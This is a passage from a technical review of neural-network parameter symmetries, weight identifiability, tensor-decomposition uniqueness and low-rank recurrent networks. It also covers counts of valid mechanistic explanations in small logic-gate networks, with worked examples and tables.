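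Idle units also connect the families. In the width-3 example, setting t to 0 makes the first unit idle, so its input weight can slide from 1 to 2 without affecting the output. The unit is then a copy of B, and some of B's output weight can be shifted to it. The network moves from one assignment to another while its function stays the same throughout. Şimşek and colleagues proved that if a minimal network is unique up to reordering, one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough to connect all its orderings in this way.

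The number of equivalent settings may affect how easily a network trains. In an experiment with 50 random starting points, Şimşek and colleagues trained networks on a function that required four hidden units. Networks with five hidden units reached zero error from only some of the starting points, while networks with 45 did so consistently. Training can slow down or stop at points where the slope is zero but the error is not minimal, and a wide network inherits such points from narrower ones. By the researchers' count, families of these points greatly outnumber families of solutions when a network has few spare units, and the reverse is true when it has many, which may explain the difference in training.

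### When splitting is the only freedom left

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives a general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose the target function needs M* hidden units and training penalizes the sum of squared weights, as is common. If a wider network computes the target with the smallest possible penalty, each of its hidden units is either idle or a scaled copy of one of those M* units. Each copy has a share c of its original, and its input and output weights are the original's multiplied by √c. The shares of each original's copies add up to 1.

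For example, an original unit with input weight 2 and output weight 2 contributes 4 ReLU(x). With shares of 0.25 and 0.75, one copy has both weights equal to 1 and the other has both equal to √3. Together they contribute 1 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x) = 4 ReLU(x). The sum of squared weights is 8 before the split and remains 8 for any choice of shares, so the penalty is the same for all of them. The penalty does rule out cancelling pairs, because they add to the sum of squares without changing the network's output.

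More data does not settle the shares either. Rügamer shows that in these networks, as data accumulates, epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge) can disappear for the function but persist for the weights, although researchers usually expect more data to eliminate it. He generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden units, then sampled weight settings that fitted between 64 and 16,384 examples. At width 5, the predictions converged on the true function as the data grew, but the variance of the weights stayed constant. That variance vanished when he considered one ordering of the hidden units at a time. At widths up to 40, the samples also ranged over different shares, and their spread closely matched his theoretical distribution.

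The theorem requires that no smaller network can produce the target, that the activations of the target's units are linearly independent, and that no two units have input weights along the same line. It also describes the target as identifiable, which the other conditions do not guarantee.

An example from Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, shows why. The tent function is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and falls back to zero at x = 1. Two networks with three ReLU units each compute it:

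- Right-facing: ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- Left-facing: ReLU(−x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x)

The two networks compute the same function because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, so the difference between them is (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1), which is zero. Neither network has a spare unit, since the tent has three corners and a ReLU unit can make only one. Reordering and scaling the units cannot turn one network into the other, because scaling by a positive number cannot reverse the direction a unit faces.

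| x | Activations, right-facing | Activations, left-facing | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

These networks have biases, but replacing the constant 1 with a second input gives a function that bias-free networks can compute. This function meets all of Rügamer's explicit conditions but has two minimal networks, with equal sums of squared weights. His result should therefore be read as applying only to targets already known to have a single minimal network, up to reordering and scaling.

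### What happens to the hidden activations

Theiss and colleagues define a feature as the list of one hidden unit's activations across a set of inputs. They prove that the effect of any sequence of these symmetries on the features reduces to three operations and their inverses: adding a feature, duplicating one, and scaling one.

| Change to the weights | Effect on the features |
|---|---|
| Scaling a ReLU unit, or flipping the signs of a tanh unit | Scaling |
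| Splitting a unit into copies | Duplication |
| Inserting an idle unit | Addition |
| Inserting a cancelling group | Addition, then duplication |

Reordering the units only reorders the features. Turning the right-facing tent network into the left-facing one involves adding three left-facing features, then removing the three right-facing ones.

The activation function determines which features survive every such sequence. All the features of a minimal network survive with tanh, with even functions such as a bell curve, and with activation functions that have no special symmetry. For example, every equivalent tanh network that these symmetries can reach from A and B, however wide, contains at least one unit with activations proportional to tanh(x) and one with activations proportional to tanh(2x). With ReLU, the locations of the corners survive, but the directions the units face do not. Every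 network in the tent function's family has a unit with its corner at −1, one at 0 and one at 1, and each of these may face either way.

Everything else about the activations can vary. Theiss and colleagues studied how much by comparing a network's representational similarity matrix (its table of dot products) with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings. Among ReLU networks that compute the same function, the range of possible correlations with the reference grows with width up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent (none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed), the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P inputs, this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare units. With ten such test images, 44 spare units would be enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or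 −1 without changing any output.

The method is to add extra units whose combined output is zero, then increase their input weights and shrink their output weights until their activations dominate the dot products. Theiss and colleagues demonstrated it on XOR, where training had found six solutions with two ReLU units each. The solutions fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. When the researchers added one feature to a solution from one family, duplicated that feature and scaled it up, the solution's similarity matrix came to resemble that of the other family.

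This result shows that such networks can exist, but training may not produce them. A penalty on the sum of squared weights makes them less likely, because idle units with large weights increase the penalty. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, all the equivalent ReLU settings with the smallest sum of squares have the same similarity matrix, regardless of width. The six XOR solutions meet these conditions, but the tent function does not, because its two networks have equal sums of squares and different activations.

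Rügamer's splits all give the same similarity matrix. A copy with share c has activations √c times those of the original, so it contributes c times as much to each dot product, and the shares add up to 1. Under the penalty, extra width can therefore keep adding dimensions of equivalent weight settings without changing the geometry of the activations.

### From equivalent weights to mechanisms

For A and B, the 30 assignments at width 5 all describe the same algorithm, which computes tanh(x) and tanh(2x) and adds them in the same proportions. The assignments differ only in which units compute each part. If each equivalent setting counted as a separate mechanism, a wide network would have infinitely many mechanisms for even the simplest function.

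Spare units can still affect a search for circuits. Suppose all the output weights in a width-5 network are positive, and a circuit passes if its output has the right sign. Both tanh(x) and tanh(2x) have the same sign as x, so all 31 non-empty subsets of the five units pass, compared with three in the minimal network. If a circuit must instead reproduce the exact output, only the full set passes. Spare units can therefore give a single network more explanations without adding an algorithm, and a loose test makes this effect much larger.

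The tent networks make a better case for two mechanisms. Deleting the middle unit from the right-facing network leaves the output correct for negative x and wrong for positive x. Deleting it from the left-facing network does the opposite. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, predicting the effects of damage requires the finer description. But both tent networks have the minimum width, so this difference doesn't depend on spare capacity. Spare capacity allows a network to mix the two versions. A network with six units can contain both, with the output weights of one multiplied by any fraction and those of the other by one minus that fraction.

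A count of equivalent settings includes only networks that compute the same function on all inputs, so it also leaves out many differences that matter to interpretability. The two families of XOR solutions agree on the task's four inputs but compute different functions elsewhere, so no symmetry connects them. No symmetry connects the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition either, because they give the candidate answers different scores. We therefore cannot tell from the count whether separately trained networks use the same algorithm.

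### Functions that determine their weights

Large networks do not always have such freedom, because whether a unit is spare depends on the function the network computes. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied ReLU networks of any depth in which the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. They proved that every such architecture has an open set of identifiable weight settings, for which the function determines the weights up to reordering and scaling. Because the set is open, all settings sufficiently close to one in the set are also identifiable.

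The theorem has no upper limit on width. A network with two inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 4,001 weights and biases. Grillo and Montúfar's result implies that small changes to these can alter the function in up to 3,001 independent ways, since the scaling symmetry removes one for each hidden unit. Intuitively, each unit in a single hidden layer creases the function along its own line, so a network needs all 1,000 units to produce a function with 1,000 different creases.

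However, the "most" in the title refers to architectures, not to weight settings. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) caution in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that an architecture can have identifiable settings even if typical ones are not. With one hidden layer, typical settings usually are identifiable. The paper cites an earlier proof that for generic weights, which exclude special coincidences, reordering and scaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. The tent function relies on such a coincidence, because its output weights of 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero. If any one of them changed slightly, the resulting function would have only one minimal network.

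Training may make such coincidences more likely, though. A wide network trained with a weight penalty on a function that needs five units will tend to develop units that are exact copies of each other, and weights with such copies are not generic. We can therefore infer little about a trained network with spare capacity from a theorem about generic weights.

Grillo and Montúfar proved that removing every unnecessary unit from a network doesn't always make it identifiable. They constructed an open set of weight settings in which no hidden unit can be removed, but the weights can still change continuously, in ways other than scaling, without affecting the function. Some architectures contain both this kind of open set and an identifiable one.

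A tiny network, with one unit in each of two hidden layers, shows how this can happen:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + c) − 1 − c)

For any c greater than −1, this equals ReLU(x − 1). The inner unit has its corner at x = −c, but the outer unit is inactive there, so the corner doesn't appear in the output. The network needs both units, because a layer with none would make the output constant, but c can take any value in this range. Changing c changes the inner activations but not the steps of the calculation, so a network with a different c is a weak candidate for a second mechanism.

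Hidden corners are one of the new symmetries that Gegenfurtner and colleagues found in networks with two hidden layers. Another arises because units in the second hidden layer receive only non-negative inputs, so a unit whose weights and bias are all non-negative never switches off and behaves like a linear function. Such units can compensate when others reverse direction, as the left-facing and right-facing versions do in the tent example. Symmetries can also depend on the network as a whole. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable when studied separately, but the complete network is not, so checking a deep network layer by layer could miss some of its symmetries.

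Extra width can also have the opposite effect. Gegenfurtner and colleagues studied generic networks with two hidden layers and at least two units in both the input and the first hidden layer. They proved that if any second-layer unit is active somewhere along a first-layer crease, that crease appears in the same place in every equivalent generic network. A wider second layer provides more units that could be active along each crease, which suggests that hidden creases should become rarer as that layer grows. However, the theorem does not give their frequency, and none of these existence results establishes how often a trained network of a given width and depth has hidden symmetries.

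## How rank affects the number of possible decompositions

In a generic ReLU network with one hidden layer, the only ways to change the weights without changing the function are to reorder the hidden units or rescale their weights. If the two weight matrices are multiplied with no nonlinearity between them, many more changes preserve their product, and the number depends on the product's rank. LoRA updates have this form, and so do recurrent networks whose weight matrix is the product of two thinner matrices.

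### Factoring a matrix

Suppose a matrix W of rank r equals AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(AG)(G⁻¹B) = AB = W

because G and its inverse cancel. G has r² entries, and almost any choice of them is invertible, so the equivalent factorisations form a family of dimension r². The dimension is 1 for r = 1, 4 for r = 2 and 64 for r = 8. At r = 1, the only freedom is to multiply A by a number and divide B by it.

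There are no other factorisations with inner width r. Each column of W is a combination of A's columns, and W's columns span an r-dimensional subspace, so A's r columns must be a basis for that subspace. Any two bases for it differ by some invertible G, and A determines B. By the same argument, B's rows always span the row space of W. Every factorisation therefore uses the same r-dimensional subspaces of the input and output, and only the axes for describing the r numbers in between can change.

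For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input, can be factorised in more than one way. One factorisation passes on the two input numbers separately. Another computes their sum and difference, then recovers the original numbers. A researcher labelling the inner units would call them "first number" and "second number" in the first case and "sum" and "difference" in the second, although both factorisations compute the same map.

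A LoRA update with r = 8 in a 768 × 768 matrix has 12,288 trainable numbers. If its rank is exactly 8, it has only 12,224 degrees of freedom, because different settings of those numbers can produce the same update. The update determines an eight-dimensional subspace, but not eight individual directions within it. A researcher can single out directions by adding a requirement. For example, the singular value decomposition requires the axes to be perpendicular, which leaves one choice, apart from signs, if the nonzero singular values are all different. Other axes would be equally consistent with W, because the uniqueness comes from the added requirement.

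If the inner width exceeds the rank of W, the family of possible decompositions is larger, and its members can differ by more than a choice of axes. This is because inner units that don't affect the output can still respond to input directions that W maps to zero.

### Why a third index removes most of the freedom

Some layers multiply their inputs together, and a matrix is not enough to describe them. They need a three-way array, which is a stack of matrices of the same size. The simplest such array multiplies one entry from each of three vectors, and any array is a sum of simple terms of this kind:

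Tᵢⱼₖ = Aᵢ₁Bⱼ₁Cₖ₁ + … + AᵢRBⱼRCₖR

The smallest R that works is the array's tensor rank. Each term uses one column from each of the factor matrices A, B and C.

Stacking matrices restricts the choice of axes because the same terms must produce every matrix in the stack. Suppose a stack has two matrices, with the identity on top and a matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere underneath. The "first number" and "second number" axes work for both, with weights 1 and 1 for the top matrix and 1 and 2 for the bottom one. The "sum" and "difference" axes work for the top matrix but cannot produce the bottom one, because any weighted combination of their two terms has equal entries on its diagonal. Apart from order and scaling, the first pair of terms is the only pair that works for both matrices. If the bottom matrix were twice the identity, it would add no constraint, and any axes that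 worked for the top matrix would work for both.

A theorem by J. Kruskal gives a general condition for uniqueness. It uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, which is the largest k such that *every* set of k columns is linearly independent. (The ordinary rank requires only *some* set of k independent columns.) If kA, kB and kC are the Kruskal ranks of the three factor matrices, and

kA + kB + kC ≥ 2R + 2

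then the array has tensor rank R and no other decomposition into R terms, apart from reordering and scaling. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a recent geometric proof. In the two-matrix example, R is 2 and all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so the condition holds with 6 ≥ 6. With twice the identity at the bottom, C has two identical columns and a Kruskal rank of 1, so the sum is only 5.

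*Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach* (Zhou, Iacovides and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example in which the condition fails. Zhou and colleagues recorded three signals with frequencies of 20, 40 and 41 Hz in an array indexed by frequency, time and channel, and used a standard algorithm to split it into three terms. Each run gave different terms, and the 20 Hz signal appeared in all of them. In an idealised version, the three signals have the same time course, so the time matrix has rank 1 and the sum is 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, one short of the required 8. The problem then reduces to factoring a 3 × 3 matrix, with its nine dimensions of freedom. When they added time samples that made the three time courses independent, the algorithm separated the frequencies.

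However, they state the condition with ordinary ranks, and a decomposition can meet that version without being unique. If only two of the three signals had the same time course, the time matrix would have ordinary rank 2, and the sum would reach the required 8. But the matrix's Kruskal rank would be only 1, and the two signals with the same time course could mix freely. In their corrected example, the two kinds of rank are equal.

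### How uniqueness fails as rank grows

For generic factors with 4 rows each, every set of up to four columns is linearly independent, and no set of five can be. Each factor's Kruskal rank is therefore 4 whenever R is at least 4, so the left side of the condition stays at 12 while the right side grows with R.

| R | kA + kB + kC | 2R + 2 | Condition | Decompositions of a generic 4 × 4 × 4 array into R terms |
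|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 10 | Holds | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | Holds | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | Fails | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | Fails | Infinitely many |

The last two entries come from Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*. The entry for R = 7 follows from counting parameters. Each term has 4 + 4 + 4 − 2 = 10 free numbers, since two scalings cancel, so seven terms have 70, more than the array's 64 entries. Six terms have only 60, and the existence of exactly two decompositions at R = 6 is special to arrays of this size.

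Their proof allows complex numbers, but the weights in ordinary networks are real. According to *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms* (2016), when there are several complex decompositions, the number of real ones is not known in general. A layer with real weights that matches the R = 6 row therefore may or may not have a second real decomposition.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for a unique decomposition but, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes, not necessary, so an array that fails it may still have only one. The condition misses many such cases in larger arrays. For a generic 16 × 16 × 16 array of rank R, it guarantees uniqueness up to R = 23, while Chiantini and Ottaviani's theorem guarantees uniqueness up to R = 64. The parameter count rules out uniqueness only above R = 89.

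An array can have several decompositions even when its rank is low enough for the parameter count to allow uniqueness. *One example of general unidentifiable tensors* (2013) proves that a generic 3 × 6 × 6 array of rank 8 has at least six. But few such cases are known among arrays with sides of similar length, and the paper predicts that they will disappear as arrays grow.

Each increase in the rank of a matrix enlarges its family of factorisations, but increasing the rank R of a generic three-way array usually adds no decompositions until R approaches a limit set by the array's size. The number of decompositions then becomes infinite.

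This comparison assumes that R is the array's true tensor rank. If a layer has more terms than its array requires, it can split terms just as a network can split hidden units, so its decomposition is never unique.

### Polynomial layers

A network computes a polynomial if its hidden units raise their weighted sums to a fixed power. With squares and no biases, each output is a weighted sum of terms of the form (w·x)², where w is a hidden unit's input weights. The coefficients of these polynomials form a three-way array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. Each hidden unit supplies one term, so the hidden width corresponds to R.

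With a single output, the array is just a matrix, and the choice of axes remains free:

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

A network could compute x₁² + x₂² by squaring the two inputs or by squaring their sum and difference. Adding a second output, x₁² + 2x₂², rules out the sum and difference, because the two outputs correspond to the two matrices stacked earlier. More outputs can therefore make a hidden layer easier to identify without changing its width.

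Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, used this connection to derive conditions on layer widths. Raising a unit's weighted sum to the power q gives an array with q + 1 indices, since the input weights appear q times and the output weights once. For an array with D indices, the Kruskal ranks must add up to at least 2R + D − 1, as *Broad Spectrum Structure Discovery in Large-Scale Higher-Order Networks* (2025) states. For a network with d inputs, R hidden units and e outputs, generic weights then give

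q × min(R, d) + min(R, e) ≥ 2R + q

which is equivalent to Usevich and colleagues' condition for one hidden layer. The table applies it to networks with ten inputs and ten outputs.

| Hidden width | Smallest power that guarantees identifiable weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 22 |

For squared activations, the guarantee of uniqueness ends at width 14, but the decomposition may still be unique at larger widths. Uniqueness must fail by width 29, because 29 hidden units have 551 free parameters after scaling, while the ten quadratic outputs have only 550 coefficients. Higher powers help preserve uniqueness because they put each unit's input weights into more entries of the array.

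Usevich and colleagues proved that a deep network is identifiable if each pair of neighbouring weight matrices is identifiable on its own, with the pair's number of inputs capped at the width of the narrowest layer so far. In this theorem, "identifiable" means only that almost every function the architecture can compute has finitely many weight settings, not necessarily just one, ignoring reordering and scaling. By contrast, Gegenfurtner and colleagues' ReLU networks could pass a pairwise check and still have symmetries as a whole.

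The theorem implies that networks whose layers never widen are generically identifiable under mild conditions. If such a network has several outputs, squaring activations are enough in every layer. The theorem's condition is harder to meet when the network widens after a bottleneck. With ten inputs, hidden layers of two and ten units, and ten outputs, the condition requires an exponent of 10 in the second hidden layer. If the first hidden layer had ten units, an exponent of 2 would be enough. Adding width before a layer can therefore help identify that layer's weights.

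All of these results exclude a negligible set of special weights, such as those in which two hidden units read the same direction. But training may favour such weights, as it may in ReLU networks.

### Bilinear layers

Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies these layers because they perform almost as well as the types common in language models and because a three-way array describes them exactly.

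Many different arrays give the same function. For example, if a unit multiplies x₁ by x₂, exchanging its two sets of weights changes the array but not the function, because x₂x₁ equals x₁x₂. In general, a table of weights for pairs of inputs is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part cancels because both sums receive the same input. Kruskal's theorem could therefore show that an array determines its terms without showing that the function determines them.

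Pearce and colleagues discard the antisymmetric part. They then choose one output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and decompose its symmetric matrix into perpendicular eigenvectors. The output becomes a weighted sum of squares, λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² and so on. For the unit above, this gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The unit's weights suggest one multiplication, while the eigenvectors suggest a comparison of two squares. Both describe the same calculation.

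In networks that recognised handwritten digits, few eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke in different positions. Another test used images labelled "true" if they resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. One squared term was enough to express the rule because (v·x)² is large whether the image x resembles the picture v or its negative.

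The leading eigenvectors also had an average similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 across separately trained networks of the same size, where 1 would be a perfect match. Similarity generally increased with model size. However, each digit has its own perpendicular axes, while Kruskal's theorem is about a single set of terms shared by all the outputs. The agreement shows that training shapes the leading part of each digit's matrix consistently, and perpendicular axes make that consistency easy to see. It does not show whether the networks' individual hidden units also agreed.

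### Recurrent networks of limited rank

In a recurrent network, the rank of the weight matrix limits how many directions of activity can feed back on themselves. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) studied networks whose weights were the sum of a random matrix and a designed matrix of low rank. A designed matrix of rank 1 has entries mᵢnⱼ/N, where m and n are vectors with one entry for each of the N units. The recurrent part of the average activity then lies along m. If m and n overlap strongly enough, the network has two stable states without any input, so it can store one of two values. Otherwise, it needs external input to produce structured activity.

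The repertoire of such networks grows quickly with rank. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed networks for four tasks of increasing complexity, and rank 2 was enough for the hardest, in which a context signal determines which evidence the network should add up. This result concerns the range of tasks a network could do, not the number of ways it could do one task. Still, a mechanism that needs two feedback directions is impossible at rank 1, so some kinds of multiplicity require a larger repertoire.

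Even at rank 1, many weight settings give the same behaviour. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) analyses linear networks with an input vector m, an output vector z and recurrent weights uvᵀ/N. With 100 units, the four vectors contain 400 numbers, but the output depends on only four overlaps between them: z with m, z with u, v with m, and v with u. The other two overlaps (m with u and z with v) and the squared lengths of the four vectors do not affect the output, but they do affect how the network learns.

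Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks gave identical outputs, and adding noise to the input did not reveal a difference. When both were trained further on the same task, their outputs diverged, and one network's error plateaued before falling again. Further training can therefore reveal differences in connectivity that ordinary tests miss.

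If the 2 × 2 table of visible overlaps is invertible, a linear change of coordinates turns any such network into any other with the same table. Both networks then update the same two internal variables by the same rules, so they are the same mechanism at the level of the algorithm, much like two factorisations of the same matrix. A researcher who wants to predict how the networks will learn still has to distinguish them.

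Extra rank can also have effects other than providing alternatives. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks by reinforcement learning to stop at a reward zone on a virtual track. On some trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to estimate its position from its speed. They split the trained recurrent matrix by singular value decomposition into modes (matrices of rank 1), ordered from strongest to weakest. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the others, and their activity closely followed location.

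A network rebuilt from only the first five modes earned more than 75% of the rewards. Earning more than 99% required at least 224 modes. A network with 128 modes did well at the speeds used in training, but at half the usual speed it earned no rewards on trials without a cue.

To find out what the weaker modes did, Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step, which caused an error in the location estimate. The full network corrected the error on the next step, but a network reduced to two modes before that step did not. Removing the connections from later modes to either of the first two also eliminated rewards on uncued trials, while removing feedback from the fourth and later modes onto themselves had no effect. The weaker modes therefore seem to correct the main estimate rather than duplicate it. Hawes and Nolan found similar corrections in a two-dimensional maze, and they checked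 the one-dimensional results across models with different architectures.

In these networks, a higher rank means that the single explanation has more parts. Under a loose test, it could still look as if there were more explanations. For example, if a set of modes only has to earn 75% of the rewards at normal speed, the first five modes pass, and so do many larger sets. Most of these sets fail if the test requires nearly perfect performance at unfamiliar speeds.

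### What a correlation between rank and multiplicity would show

No study appears to have plotted rank directly against a count of distinct mechanisms, so any link between the two is an inference from the results above. Higher rank enlarges the family of matrix factorisations without adding algorithms, usually leaves a generic three-way array's decomposition unique up to a limit, and expands what a recurrent network can do. Together, these results don't suggest that the number of mechanisms rises steadily with rank. Some researchers nevertheless use low rank to narrow the set of solutions, as *JEDI* (2026) does for recurrent networks fitted to neural recordings.

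A positive correlation between rank and the number of mechanisms across a mixed collection of networks would be hard to interpret, because differences between tasks could cause it. Suppose networks for an easy task all settle at rank 2 and use one mechanism, while networks for a hard task settle at rank 20 and use four. Pooling them would produce a strong correlation even if rank made no difference within either task. This worry is realistic because *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) found that the rank of the changes made by training depends strongly on the task, and *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) concludes that the range of solutions is above all a property of the task. In the 2021 paper, three tasks produced substantially different solutions, and a fourth, context-dependent integration,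 produced much less variety.

The training regime also affects which of the possible solutions a network learns. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), gradient descent with strong feature learning found low-rank solutions. The task did not require low rank, since a chain of N units, each passing its signal to the next, has rank N − 1 and an error that shrinks exponentially as N grows. If weaker feature learning raised the rank and also left more of each network's random starting weights in place, rank and variation across networks could rise together without either causing the other.

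Rank can also affect which networks enter the sample. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing training to adjust more ranks made learning more stable on working-memory tasks. If many low-rank runs fail, and a researcher counts mechanisms only in successful networks, the low-rank networks that remain may all use whichever mechanism is easiest to learn. The correlation between rank and the number of mechanisms would then reflect how easy the mechanisms are to learn, not how many of them low-rank weights can represent.

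Effective rank raises a different problem because, as Gu and colleagues found, it may barely change with nominal rank. A study would have to vary nominal rank among networks with the same effective rank to isolate the effect of unused capacity. Isolating the effect of effective rank would require setting it by intervention, since running two mechanisms side by side may itself cause a network to use more directions.

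The number of decompositions found depends on how they are counted. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that could transfer the answer from one input to another in more than 90% of interchange interventions. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A different cut-off can change these sizes, and in ten networks the size changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Counting each structure separately could therefore show more decompositions at higher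 rank, while counting interchangeable circuits as one could show no change in the same networks.

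## Counting valid explanations inside small networks

Researchers have directly counted how the number of mechanisms changes with a network's width, but nobody has yet done this for rank. A network with a few dozen connections is small enough for a computer to try every circuit and every interpretation of it. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on logic gates, and their study provides most of the evidence that the number of valid explanations within a network rises with its size. Each count covers a single trained network, so the counts don't measure variation across networks.

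### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues call the first strategy "where-then-what". The researcher looks for a circuit that replicates the network's behaviour, then works out which logic gates the circuit implements. The circuit must have zero circuit error, which for XOR means that the circuit alone gives the right answer on all four inputs.

The interpretation must also pass a second test, called mapping consistency. An interpretation labels every unit's activations as true or false and assigns each unit a gate. On every input, applying a unit's gate to its incoming labels must produce the unit's own label. Suppose the only unit feeding the output is active for every input except (0, 0), and the researcher reads it as OR. No gate can then describe the output unit, because the OR unit is labeled true for both (0, 1) and (1, 1), while XOR is true for (0, 1) and false for (1, 1). If a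 second unit feeding the output computes AND, the output unit's gate can be "OR and not AND".

One circuit can pass this test with many sets of labels. Calling the AND unit's active state "false" instead of "true" makes it a NAND unit (not both), and the output gate changes from "first but not second" to "first and second". Units with graded activations allow even more labelings. If a unit's activation is 0.1 for (0, 0), 0.5 for the two mixed inputs and 0.9 for (1, 1), a dividing line at 0.3 makes it an OR unit and a line at 0.7 makes it an AND unit.

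The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places that could hold its intermediate values. An algorithm and a place pass as a pair if their interchange intervention accuracy is perfect, meaning that every swap has the effect on the output that the algorithm predicts.

In the XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, neither strategy gave a unique answer. The first found 85 error-free circuits among the 262,144 possible subsets of the network's 18 connections, or about one for every 3,000 subsets. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, which makes roughly 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The second strategy found 159 perfect mappings that were also minimal, meaning they had no superfluous units. Several algorithms mapped perfectly onto the network, and a single algorithm could do so in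 more than one place.

The figure of 45,500 reflects the number of interpretations more than the number of circuits. Many of the interpretations may differ only in ways a reader would call notational, as AND and NAND do in the example above. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because each had to predict the effects of interventions.

### One network with two readings

Some of the disagreements do concern the algorithm. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, gives a hand-built example with one hidden layer of three units. The first unit (h₁) copies A, the second (h₂) copies B, and the third (h₃) computes A AND B. The output unit returns 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds 0.5.

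In the post, a professor gives the weights to two students. Alice finds the two-case algorithm, in which the output unit computes the OR of "A without B" (h₁ − h₃) and "B without A" (h₂ − h₃). Bob finds the not-both algorithm, in which the output unit computes the AND of "not both" (1 − h₃) and "at least one" (h₁ + h₂ − h₃).

| A | B | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice: h₁ − h₃, h₂ − h₃ | Bob: 1 − h₃, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | Output |
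|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both readings also pass interchange intervention tests if the experimenter is allowed to overwrite combinations of activations such as h₁ − h₃. The sum of Alice's two values determines the output, as does the sum of Bob's, so replacing one value in either pair while holding the other fixed always has the predicted effect.

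The third unit makes this possible. In the two-unit not-both network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so no combination of them can distinguish "A without B" from "B without A". In the two-unit two-case network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations, so no combination of them can compute "at least one". Each of the smaller networks supports one of the two algorithms, and the larger one supports both. A spare unit can therefore add a new algorithm to the valid explanations, not just a new location for an existing one.

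*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the choice between Alice's and Bob's algorithms is subjective. That goes a little too far, because the two are equally valid only if the experimenter may swap combinations of units. If the experimenter may swap only whole units, Bob's algorithm still passes, with "at least one" in the first two units together and the AND in the third, but Alice's fails wherever she places its two values. One could also set aside both readings and say the network computes A + B − 2(A AND B), which is what its weights do.

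### What happens when the network grows

For the size experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of k units each, and n outputs, one per logic gate. They varied k from 2 to 5. The table lists their median counts alongside the numbers of connections and connection subsets in a network with one output.

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10 | 40 | 4-fold |
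| Subsets of connections | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 billion-fold |
| Median explanations, circuit first | 38 | 910,000 | 24,000-fold |
| Median explanations, algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 | 460-fold |

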